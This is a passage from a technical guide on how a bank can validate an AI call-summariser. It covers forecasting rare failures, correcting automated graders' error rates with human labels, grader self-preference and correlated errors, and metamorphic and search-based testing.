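Sampling more calls soon becomes impractical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls direct sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Yet *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures nobody saw during development are likely to appear once enough people use a system.

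Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*) try to forecast rare failures across many requests from a test with far fewer. Even if every request in the test produced an acceptable response, some may have come closer to failure than others. The researchers estimate each request's probability of failure, either from the token probabilities or by running the request many times, and then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

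They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Under an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

For the summariser, suppose one call in 100 has at least a 1% chance of an omission, and one call in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. The scores are about −1.53 and −1.10, so the score rises by 0.43 with each tenfold increase in calls. Extending the line to 50,000 calls gives a score of about −0.37, or a probability of 24%. The bank should expect the summariser to omit something from the month's worst call about one time in four, although no call in the test had nearly that high a chance of an omission.

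Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest failure probability among up to 90,000 requests and the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000. Their forecast of the highest failure probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

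Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something nobody has seen, but poor for a validation report. When Jones and colleagues used tests of 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one failure, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. With errors that large, the bank could not tell whether to expect one serious failure a year or 20.

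The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ, and their forecasts covered at most a few thousand times as many requests as the test. With only ten scores, a different sample of calls could change the slope of the line considerably. The bank would also need at least 100 runs of each call to estimate a probability near 1%, so 1,000 calls would require 100,000 summaries, far too many for people to check.

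Later work has improved parts of this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test did not include new kinds of request. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of one rare failure, excessive use of computing resources, varied substantially with the language model and the assumed mix of requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs because it concentrates on partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. The method identifies these from the language model's internal activity, which a bank that buys access from a vendor usually cannot see.

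For now, a bank should base the limit in its validation report on calls that people have checked, and use a forecast mainly to decide which calls to check next. The ten calls with the highest failure probabilities are worth listening to even if the forecast is wrong, because the validator may learn what makes them difficult.

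## Automated graders and how to correct for their errors

Most of the checks described so far need people to listen to calls. Checking a month's 50,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 150 full-time employees. Human ratings are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared language models with experts on executives' decisions, found human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, but notes that a second group of experts would produce different numbers and that the first group may be unavailable when a new model needs testing.

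Banks can therefore use graders, automated systems that score another system's text. A grader can score all 50,000 summaries overnight, but it makes errors of its own.

### Three kinds of grader

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the summariser, the first text is the transcript and the second is a sentence from the summary. This catches invented refunds fairly well. But summary C from the earlier example, which left out the disputed fee, would pass because every sentence in it is true. To catch omissions, the validator has to reverse the test and check whether the summary supports "The customer disputes a $35 fee". Someone must first list the facts each summary should contain.

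Embedding similarity compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that Hansen used to represent meaning, one sentence at a time. To measure completeness, software finds the summary sentence most similar to each transcript sentence and averages the results:

completeness = (1/n) × [max cos(c₁, a) + … + max cos(cₙ, a)]

Here c₁ to cₙ are the transcript's sentences, and each maximum is over the sentences a in the summary. An hour-long call has hundreds of sentences, including greetings and security questions, and a good summary leaves out nearly all of them. The validator can give important sentences more weight, but must then decide which sentences are important, which is most of the summariser's job.

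The third kind of grader is a language model that receives the transcript, the summary and a rubric. It can look for omissions without a list of facts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described early versions that either chose the better of two answers or scored a single answer. The paper warned that scores may miss subtle differences and shift when the grader's model changes.

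Giving an automated grader a fine scoring scale adds little. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers about meetings from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality. A bank would probably do better with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the summary include every promise the agent made?"

### The charge of circularity

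If a bank doesn't trust a language model to summarise a call, it seems odd to trust another to check the summary. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, pointing out that the grader may share the misconceptions of the system it grades, and that a grader nobody can explain may itself fail a review of conceptual soundness.

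The objection is decisive against a bank that accepts the grader's scores without checking them. But the grader has a much narrower task than the summariser, because it only flags or passes each summary. People can listen to a sample of the calls and decide which it should have done, though they need a rule for summaries on which experts disagree. The bank can therefore do ordinary outcomes analysis on the grader, even though it can't on the summariser. Doctors use laboratory tests in much the same way, once they know how often a test misses sick patients and how often it flags healthy ones.

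The grader needs its own entry in the bank's records, with a fixed version, a fixed prompt and a measured error rate. If the version or prompt changes, the bank needs to measure the error rate again.

### An early proposal from banking

Sudjianto and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo and the software company H2O.ai, proposed human-calibrated automated testing (HCAT) for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Software groups the documents by topic and samples them, much as Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest for calls, and a language model then writes questions about them. A bank with recorded calls already has its test inputs, so it only needs to group and sample the calls.

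For scoring, they prefer embeddings and entailment models to a language model with a rubric because they consider the calculations transparent. The calculations are only partly transparent, since anyone can check an average of similarities, but the embeddings come from neural networks that are hard to explain.

Their measure of completeness also has a flaw. They suggest using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of sentences into another, and approximate it by the average distance between every pair of sentences. A perfect copy of a text should be at distance zero from the original, but this average would be well above zero for any text whose sentences differ in meaning.

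The most useful part of HCAT is its calibration against human judgment, which has two stages. The first, probability calibration, converts a raw score into the probability that a person would call the summary good. People label a sample, and the validator fits a curve, often a logistic regression. Suppose the fitted curve is:

probability of "good" = 1 / (1 + e^−(10s − 6))

A summary with a score s of 0.8 then has an 88% chance of being good. At 0.6 the chance is 50%, and at 0.5 it is 27%.

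The second stage, conformal prediction, determines which of these probabilities are clear enough to act on. People label another 99 summaries. For each summary, the validator calculates one minus the probability that the curve gave to the human label. If the curve gave "good" a probability of 88% and the person chose "good", the result is 0.12. If the person chose "bad", it is 0.88. The validator sorts the 99 results and, for 90% confidence, takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

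If that value is 0.70, the validator keeps every label with a probability of at least 30% (1 − 0.70). That leaves only "good" for the summary that scored 0.8 and only "bad" for the one that scored 0.5. Both labels remain for the one that scored 0.6, so a person should check it.

If new summaries resemble the labelled ones, the labels kept will include the human's label at least 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all summaries, so if 9% of summaries are bad, a grader that labels everything "good" is right 91% of the time and meets the guarantee without finding any of the bad ones. A bank that cares about missed promises should calculate a separate threshold from bad summaries alone.

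HCAT is mainly a way to decide which summaries a person should check. A validator also has to report what share of all summaries are bad, with a margin of error. Later researchers worked on estimating that share, mostly with language models as graders. They accepted that nobody could explain the grader and measured its errors instead.

### Agreement with experts

The usual evidence that an automated grader is reliable is how often it agrees with people. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites an early finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

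A grader's rate of agreement with people can be misleading when most summaries are good. Suppose people have listened to the calls behind 300 summaries and found 100 bad and 200 good. The grader flags 80 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity, the share of bad summaries it flags, is 80%. It wrongly flags 10 of the good ones, so its specificity, the share of good summaries it passes, is 95%. If about 9% of all summaries are bad, this grader would agree with people on about 94% of them, while a grader that never flags anything would agree on about 91%.

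Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. It is about 0.67 for the first grader and zero for the second, so it is much more informative than raw agreement. Sensitivity and specificity are better still, because they separate missed errors from false alarms. *ProactBench* (2026) uses a sensible procedure to collect such evidence. It chose its statistics in advance, drew 60 cases from five models and tabulated each human verdict against the grader's.

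When checking a grader against an expert, the choice of cases matters as much as the statistic. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) had an expert rescore 50 responses that a small Llama model had scored for invented or inconsistent content. The median difference was 4 points, and 45 of the 50 scores were within 10 points. The grader had scored 41 responses at 80 or more, and the expert scored 35 of those at 80 or more and only three below 70. This agreement is good, but because the grader had given nearly all the responses high scores, it shows that the grader raised few false alarms and reveals little about the invented content it missed.

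A bank can also choose graders by the kind of error they make. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting test, uses graders that disagreed with the human majority only by rejecting borderline material. A strict grader suits a bank that has people to review the flags, though the grader's raw flag rate will overstate the share of bad summaries.

### Correcting the error rate

Suppose the bank runs the same grader on 2,000 new summaries, and it flags 240 of them, or 12%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the grader has also missed some bad summaries. If r is the true share of bad summaries, the expected share of flags is:

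flagged rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the bad summaries that the grader catches, and the second is the good ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for r gives:

r = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Epidemiologists have used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It works only if the grader is better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes; otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

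Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to graders and added a margin of error. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/G + r² × Se(1 − Se)/B] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate, n the number of summaries graded, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. G and B are the numbers of summaries that people labelled good and bad. In the example, the three terms inside the brackets are 0.000053, 0.000195 and 0.000014. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 5.1% to 13.6%. Lee and colleagues also recommend a small-sample adjustment, which moves the interval to about 4.5% to 13.3%.

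A bank that treated the grader's flags as correct would report that 12% of summaries are bad, with an interval of 10.6% to 13.4%. That interval is much narrower, but it measures how often the grader flags summaries, and it excludes the best estimate of the share that are bad.

About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 good summaries. Most summaries are good, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many flags, and the bank measured that rate from only 10 false alarms. The corrected estimate would fall to 6.8% if there had been 14 false alarms and rise to 11.7% if there had been 6.

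Grading more summaries therefore narrows the interval very little. If the bank graded all 50,000 summaries and found the same flagged rate, the interval would still be 5.5% to 13.1%. Labelling another 600 good summaries would narrow it to 6.5% to 12.1%.

The bank should also ask whether it needs the grader. If people checked 300 randomly chosen summaries and found 28 bad, the estimate would again be 9.3%, with an interval of 6.0% to 12.6%. That interval is narrower than the corrected one and uses the same number of labels.

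Lee and colleagues worked out when adding an automated grader improves on human labels alone, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of summaries. By their formula, a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity helps only if more than about 6% of summaries are bad. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the threshold is 17%. To help measure a 1% error rate, a grader would need about 99% on both. The team tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

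Bad summaries are also hard to find. At a rate of 9.3%, people would have to check nearly 1,100 random summaries to find 100 bad ones, which would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.7 points without a grader. The bank could instead plant omissions, as in the earlier check on reviewers. But if the grader catches planted omissions more often than real ones, the bank will overestimate the grader's sensitivity, and the corrected error rate will be too low.

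### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People check a random sample of the summaries that the grader has scored, and the bank subtracts the difference between the two rates:

r = flagged rate in all summaries − (flagged rate in the sample − human error rate in the sample)

Suppose the grader flags 36 of the 300 random summaries as bad, and people find 28 of the 300 bad. The grader's rate is 2.7 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2.7%, or 9.3%. This correction is called prediction-powered inference.

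A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader only as much weight as it has earned. It starts from the human error rate in the sample and adds an adjustment:

r = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all summaries − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's flags follow the human labels. If the flags and labels are unrelated, λ is zero and the bank uses only the human labels. In the example, the grader flagged 22 of the 28 bad summaries, and λ is about 0.5.

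| Method | Human labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flags | None | 12.0% | 10.6% to 13.4% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 100 bad, 200 good | 9.3% | 5.1% to 13.6% |
| People alone | 300 random | 9.3% | 6.0% to 12.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 300 random | 9.3% | 6.1% to 12.6% |
| PPI++ | 300 random | 9.3% | 6.7% to 11.9% |

Only PPI++ clearly improves on human checking alone. Its interval is as narrow as people would get by checking about 480 summaries. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction when the labelled sample is random. It also proves that no method can do better than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions.

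*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an automated grader is no more capable than the system it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### When the corrections fail

The two methods fail in different circumstances. Suppose the bank reuses its 300 labels in a later month, when the true error rate has risen to 15%. The grader would flag about 16.3% of summaries. The sensitivity and specificity correction recovers the true 15%, but prediction-powered inference still subtracts the old 2.7 points and gives 13.6%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, which is why they prefer the older sensitivity and specificity correction despite its larger variance.

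But their preferred correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A vendor's update to the summariser could easily change them. If the new summaries omit promises in subtler ways, the grader might catch only 60% of the bad ones. If the true error rate were still 9.3%, the grader would flag 10.1% of summaries and the formula would estimate an error rate of 6.8%, so the bank would conclude that the update had helped.

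*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem for comparisons between models. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any mistake about the grader's accuracy by J. At the example's J of 0.75, overestimating specificity by one percentage point raises the estimated error rate by about 1.2 points, compared with about nine points if J were 0.1.

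Fiedler tested two language models on exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. On biology questions, J was only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B but 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, so the grader was close to guessing on Gemma's answers and moderately useful on Qwen's. When Fiedler applied one set of human labels to both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak grader and a large difference in J, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one.

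Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a correction. The bank would therefore need to label new summaries after each update. If J differs clearly between versions, the bank can't reuse the old labels. If J is low for both, no correction will help much, and the bank needs a better grader or more human graders.

### Self-preference

Researchers have often found that language models give higher scores to their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether a rubric of yes-or-no criteria would prevent this. They used criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas", so they knew which verdicts were wrong.

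Graders still favoured their own outputs. When an output failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but this ratio compares small numbers because 97% of its verdicts were right. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A panel of five graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Criteria that penalise something in the text were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria that reward it. A bank's rubric would probably include a criterion that penalises invented promises.

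Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary grading error. A model that gets a question wrong will often have trouble judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often a grader chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. In this comparison, only about half of the earlier findings they checked remained statistically significant.

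On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. But some of the bias was real. On another test, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and about half of that remained after the comparison with other models' answers.

The distinction matters less to a bank that labels its own summaries. If the grader is lenient towards the summariser, for whatever reason, it will miss more of the bad summaries in the labelled sample, so its measured sensitivity will be lower and the correction will account for the leniency. Leniency can still mislead a bank that measures sensitivity on summaries written by people or another model, or that uses one grader to choose between two vendors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) addresses the second problem by varying the grader's model family in its experiment. Similarly,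 a bank could have a grader from each vendor score both vendors' summaries.

### Errors that graders share

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several graders is not a reliable substitute for this work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

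Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. This understated the accuracy of models stronger than the grader and overstated the accuracy of weaker ones, especially those from the same company, because the grader accepted wrong answers that it had also given. A grader weaker than the model it grades could therefore flag a summary for including a promise that the grader had missed.

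Kohli measured how much a panel of graders improves on a single grader. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the usual formula for correlated samples, nine such graders carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

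When all nine graders agreed, they were right about 91% of the time. Independent graders of that accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. People disagreed on many of the items, which lowers all these figures, but the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Choosing graders from different vendors helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two graders make the same mistake:

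both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the graders' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each of the bank's graders misses 20% of bad summaries and their errors are independent, both will miss 4%. In one set of the paper's experiments, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. With those correlations, the bank's graders would both miss 9.8% of bad summaries if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they didn't. Improving the graders matters more than choosing them from different families. If each missed only 10%, both would miss 4.2% even with a correlation of 0.36.

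Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without human labels. The bank can ask two graders about a pair of opposite claims, such as "The agent promised a refund" and "The agent did not promise a refund". If both graders accept both claims, they have made the same error, because one of the claims must be false. In the worst case from their experiments, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were.

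The check gives only a minimum estimate of the graders' errors, because it can't distinguish two graders that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two that are both right. A bank that sends only disagreements to its reviewers will miss those shared errors. It should also have people listen to a random sample of the calls on which the graders agreed.

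## Generating tests that search for failures

A random sample of calls is the right way to estimate an error rate, but it is a slow way to learn how the summariser fails. If 1% of summaries omit a promise, a reviewer who listens to 500 calls will find about five bad summaries, and they may have little in common. A validator who suspects that the summariser mishandles withdrawn promises could instead write 500 calls in which the agent withdraws one, and might find 150 bad summaries.

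That 30% depends on how well the validator chose the tests, so it doesn't measure the error rate across the bank's calls. A more skilful validator would get a higher figure from the same application. To work out how much these failures add to the overall error rate, the bank needs to know how common such calls are. If agents withdraw a promise in 2% of real calls, and the summariser does equally badly on those, the failures add about 0.6 percentage points. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the overall error rate is low, because the validator may not have tested the kinds of calls that cause errors.

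Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write the two aims as separate formulas. In simplified form:

average error = p(x₁)f(x₁) + p(x₂)f(x₂) + …

failures = every x for which f(x) ≥ λ

Here x is an input, f(x) is how badly the application does on it, p(x) is how often x occurs, and λ is the level at which an error counts as a failure. The second formula omits p(x), so a call that comes up once a decade counts as much as one that comes up every hour.

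Bank validators have started to write about such searches. Garcia-Lorite and Merino cite an unpublished draft by Agus Sudjianto, *AI for Validation*, whose subtitle begins "How to Search for Failures".

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how output should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes the input in a known way. Software testers have used such rules since 1998, and the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) presents them as a way to ease the oracle problem.

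Four relations would suit the summariser, but each of them can be wrong for some calls.

| Change to the transcript | Expected effect on the summary | When the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the caller's name | The complaint and promises stay the same | The complaint is that the bank misspelled the name |
| Add a second complaint | The summary gains it and keeps the first | The customer withdraws the first complaint, or 120 words can't hold both |
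| Reorder the small talk | Nothing material changes | The small talk includes a hospital stay that explains a missed payment |
| Change the disputed amount | Only that amount changes | The new amount is large enough that the agent would have had to refer the case to a manager |

The last relation is much better than the first at catching omissions. If the summariser leaves out the disputed fee, as in summary C, changing the caller's name probably won't expose the problem, but changing $35 to $45 will, because neither summary will include the amount.

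The largest experiment so far is in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni. They collected 191 relations from earlier work, programmed 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two things in a text are related. The models' outputs violated the relations in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked 967 of the violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults.

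The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input. One program that added spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer to the question about the "apitpul of Chile" was not evidence of a failure. Other false alarms came from the software that compared outputs. It treated "unknown" and a phrase with the same meaning as different answers, and did the same with "son" and "successor", which both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I.

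At these rates, 1,000 tests of the summariser would produce about 180 violations, nearly 70 of them false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes to compare each pair of summaries, checking the violations would take 15 hours, while listening to 1,000 calls would take 500. A bank's true figures could be quite different, because the models in the experiment are now old and it did not test summarisation, although the catalogue includes 17 relations for summaries.

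Like other consistency checks, these tests can miss an error that the model repeats. When compared with known correct answers, the models' answers to about 37% of the original inputs were wrong, yet nearly three-quarters of the tests on those inputs still passed. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so a check against the correct answers alone would have missed the fault.

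Repeating a test does not filter out the false alarms either. The researchers reran all 99,099 violations nine times, and 28% of them recurred in every run. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time. Rerunning a test does not correct a bad change to its input. It makes more sense to check the changed inputs before running the test, an approach that *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies for models built for a single task.

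Terragni also points out that a violated relation shows that something is wrong but not what caused it. In an ordinary program, a failed test usually leads a developer to a particular piece of code. When the summariser violates a relation, the fault could lie in the prompt, the retrieved terms or the language model.

### Controlled changes to calls and documents

A metamorphic test only passes or fails, so a validator can learn more by applying the same kind of change at several strengths. Suppose the omission rate stays near 2% when up to 5% of the words in a transcript are wrong, but rises to 15% when 10% are wrong. The bank could then require staff to listen to the recording whenever the transcription software reports low confidence.

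*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a careful way to produce such tests. It uses seven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity. A language model writes several candidates for each level, and automatic checks reject invalid ones. One check confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still there. Another uses an entailment model to compare the meaning of the changed text with the original. The paper also measures the actual severity of each change and labels the test with that figure instead of the level requested, because a language model asked for a "slightly noisy" transcript may return one that is almost unchanged or one that nobody could follow.

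Three of the seven kinds apply directly to the documents the summariser retrieves. The validator could add terms for an unrelated product, many pages of relevant but unnecessary terms, or terms that contradict what the agent said. If the terms contradict the agent, somebody has to decide beforehand what the summariser should do. For example, if the agent promised a refund in five days and the terms allow ten, the summary should probably report five, since that is what the customer heard.

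Automatic checks will let some bad tests through, so people should read a sample of the tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* recommends deciding which failures are unacceptable before altering real data with typing errors, paraphrases and swapped names. A validator who starts with the alterations can easily waste work by producing thousands of spelling tests without any that check for withdrawn promises.

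### Finding weak segments

A validator can also look for weaknesses in existing results by comparing error rates between groups of similar calls, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest. Sudjianto and colleagues recommend looking at one property at a time and then at pairs of properties, as in long calls about joint accounts.

The worst of many groups can look bad by chance. Suppose the summariser omits a promise in 4% of calls of every kind, and the validator divides 500 calls into 25 groups of 20. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one group will contain three or more bad summaries, an apparent error rate of 15% or higher. The validator could easily think of a reason why that group is difficult.

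Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure to prevent this:

1. List yes-or-no properties of the test cases, such as "long", before looking at the errors.
2. Split the cases into two sets.
3. In the first set, calculate how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property.
4. Shuffle the yes-or-no labels at random many times, to see how large a difference chance can produce.
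5. Keep only the properties whose differences stand out from the shuffled ones.
6. Report a property only if the second set shows a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

In one test of the procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and it got 58 of 160 questions wrong. The error rate was 65% when the answer required three lookups in a row and 7.5% when it required one. The procedure confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which were versions of the same one.

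The results were very different on samples from two public benchmarks. An existing search tool, SliceLine, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one and 85% to 93% on the other. The new procedure tested 48 properties across the two and confirmed none. In a separate analysis, one property was associated with a 36-point difference in error rates in the first set of cases and a 5-point difference in the second.

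The procedure also gave false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern could exist, it still reported at least one pattern in 3% to 9% of trials. A standard correction for multiple tests, combined with the same check on the second set, did so in under 2%, so a bank has little reason to prefer the new method. More seriously, the procedure missed real differences. In simulations with samples this small, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points before the procedure confirmed it in about 80% of trials. When the procedure finds no weak segments, the reason may therefore be that the test was too small.

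A bank is in a better position because it has plenty of new calls. If old results suggest that the summariser does badly on joint accounts, the validator can draw a fresh sample of those calls. If the error rate is 14% on joint accounts and 4% elsewhere, people would need to check about 125 calls of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Grouping by topic can also hide a weakness that appears in many topics. Agents withdraw promises in calls about cards, loans and insurance, so software that groups calls by subject would spread those failures over many groups. *FailureScope* (2026) instead groups tasks mainly by which language models fail on them. It found 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. However, the groups overlap a good deal, scoring 0.119 on a measure of separation where 1 means completely distinct groups.

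### Tests written by language models

Writing test calls by hand is slow, and the results depend on the writer's imagination. A model-risk team at Wells Fargo made an early attempt to automate the work. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested systems that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Software sorted the reviews into five topics and picked ten varied examples from each. Llama 2 then turned each example into about four one-sentence reviews, giving roughly 200 tests per run.

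The tests exposed a weakness in a logistic regression that its overall accuracy had hidden. The model was right on about 93% of ordinary reviews it had not seen, but on only 84% to 90% of the short tests generated from them. BERT, an older language model, did about equally well on both. Llama 2 also labelled the tests, and people who checked its labels found 10 mistakes, mostly in reviews with mixed feelings. Li and colleagues removed these tests, which made the labels more reliable but also took out some of the most difficult cases.

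A summary has no such label, so the validator needs to write the facts first. They might be a disputed fee of $35, a refund promised early in the call, and a supervisor's refusal at the end. A language model turns these into a transcript, and the summary should contain the fee and the refusal. Someone still has to confirm that the transcript includes every fact. If the model left out the refusal, a summary that says the customer will get a refund is correct, but the test will wrongly mark it as a failure.

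A language model can write tests that it will itself fail, though it shouldn't be expected to produce every such test. *FLUKE* (2025) found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o made various changes to texts, as judged by people, and how well it coped with the changed texts. For example, GPT-4o easily rewrote texts in dialect but had considerable trouble with the rewritten texts.

### Searches guided by earlier failures

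A search can use each result to choose the next test. Huang and colleagues start with a statistical model that estimates how likely each untested input is to cause a failure, and how uncertain that estimate is. The search picks inputs that will probably cause a failure but whose estimates are still uncertain. A language model receives these inputs as examples, with instructions to identify what they have in common and write a harder one. The search then runs the new test and updates the estimates.

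Without guidance, such a search tends to repeat itself. If the first failures are arithmetic problems about counting apples, the language model writes more problems about apples. Huang and colleagues therefore choose a topic separately, favouring topics that have produced failures or that the search has rarely tried, and tell the language model to write a problem on that topic that is difficult in the same way. For the summariser, this would mean taking a withdrawn refund from a call about a card and using it in a call about a mortgage.

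In ten runs of 100 tests each, the method tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions written by Gemini 3 Pro. It found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods in which a language model writes the tests, and the failures were more varied. The method is good at finding faults, but because it searches for them, its results can't be used to estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Flash fails.

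False alarms are a particular danger here because the search builds on whatever looks like a failure. Suppose 2% of the generated calls have a mistake in their list of facts, and the summariser fails on 2% of the rest. About half of the apparent failures will be false alarms before the search begins to adapt. If the search then generates more tests like these, many of them will find mistakes in the lists instead of failures by the summariser. People should therefore check the early failures before the search uses them as examples.

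The validator should also check whether a failure recurs when the prompt is reworded or rerun. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this by rewording each prompt in 20 ways and collecting 100 responses to each version. Most of the failures it had found persisted, at average rates of tens of percent. Rates differed greatly between models. One kind of failure, involving refusals, ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a bank that changes its language model can't assume that its old list of failures still applies.

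### Coverage and when to stop

No list of tests can cover everything customers might say. Even if the bank described each call by only 20 yes-or-no features, such as "two accounts" or "promise withdrawn", there would be about a million combinations. Eight well-chosen calls are enough to cover every pair of features. But one call per pair will reveal only failures that happen nearly every time, and the method covers only features that somebody put on the list. *AutoTestForge* (2025) notes that even experts struggle to list every scenario. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call exhaustive validation infeasible and expect some failures to come from interactions that nobody considers before release.

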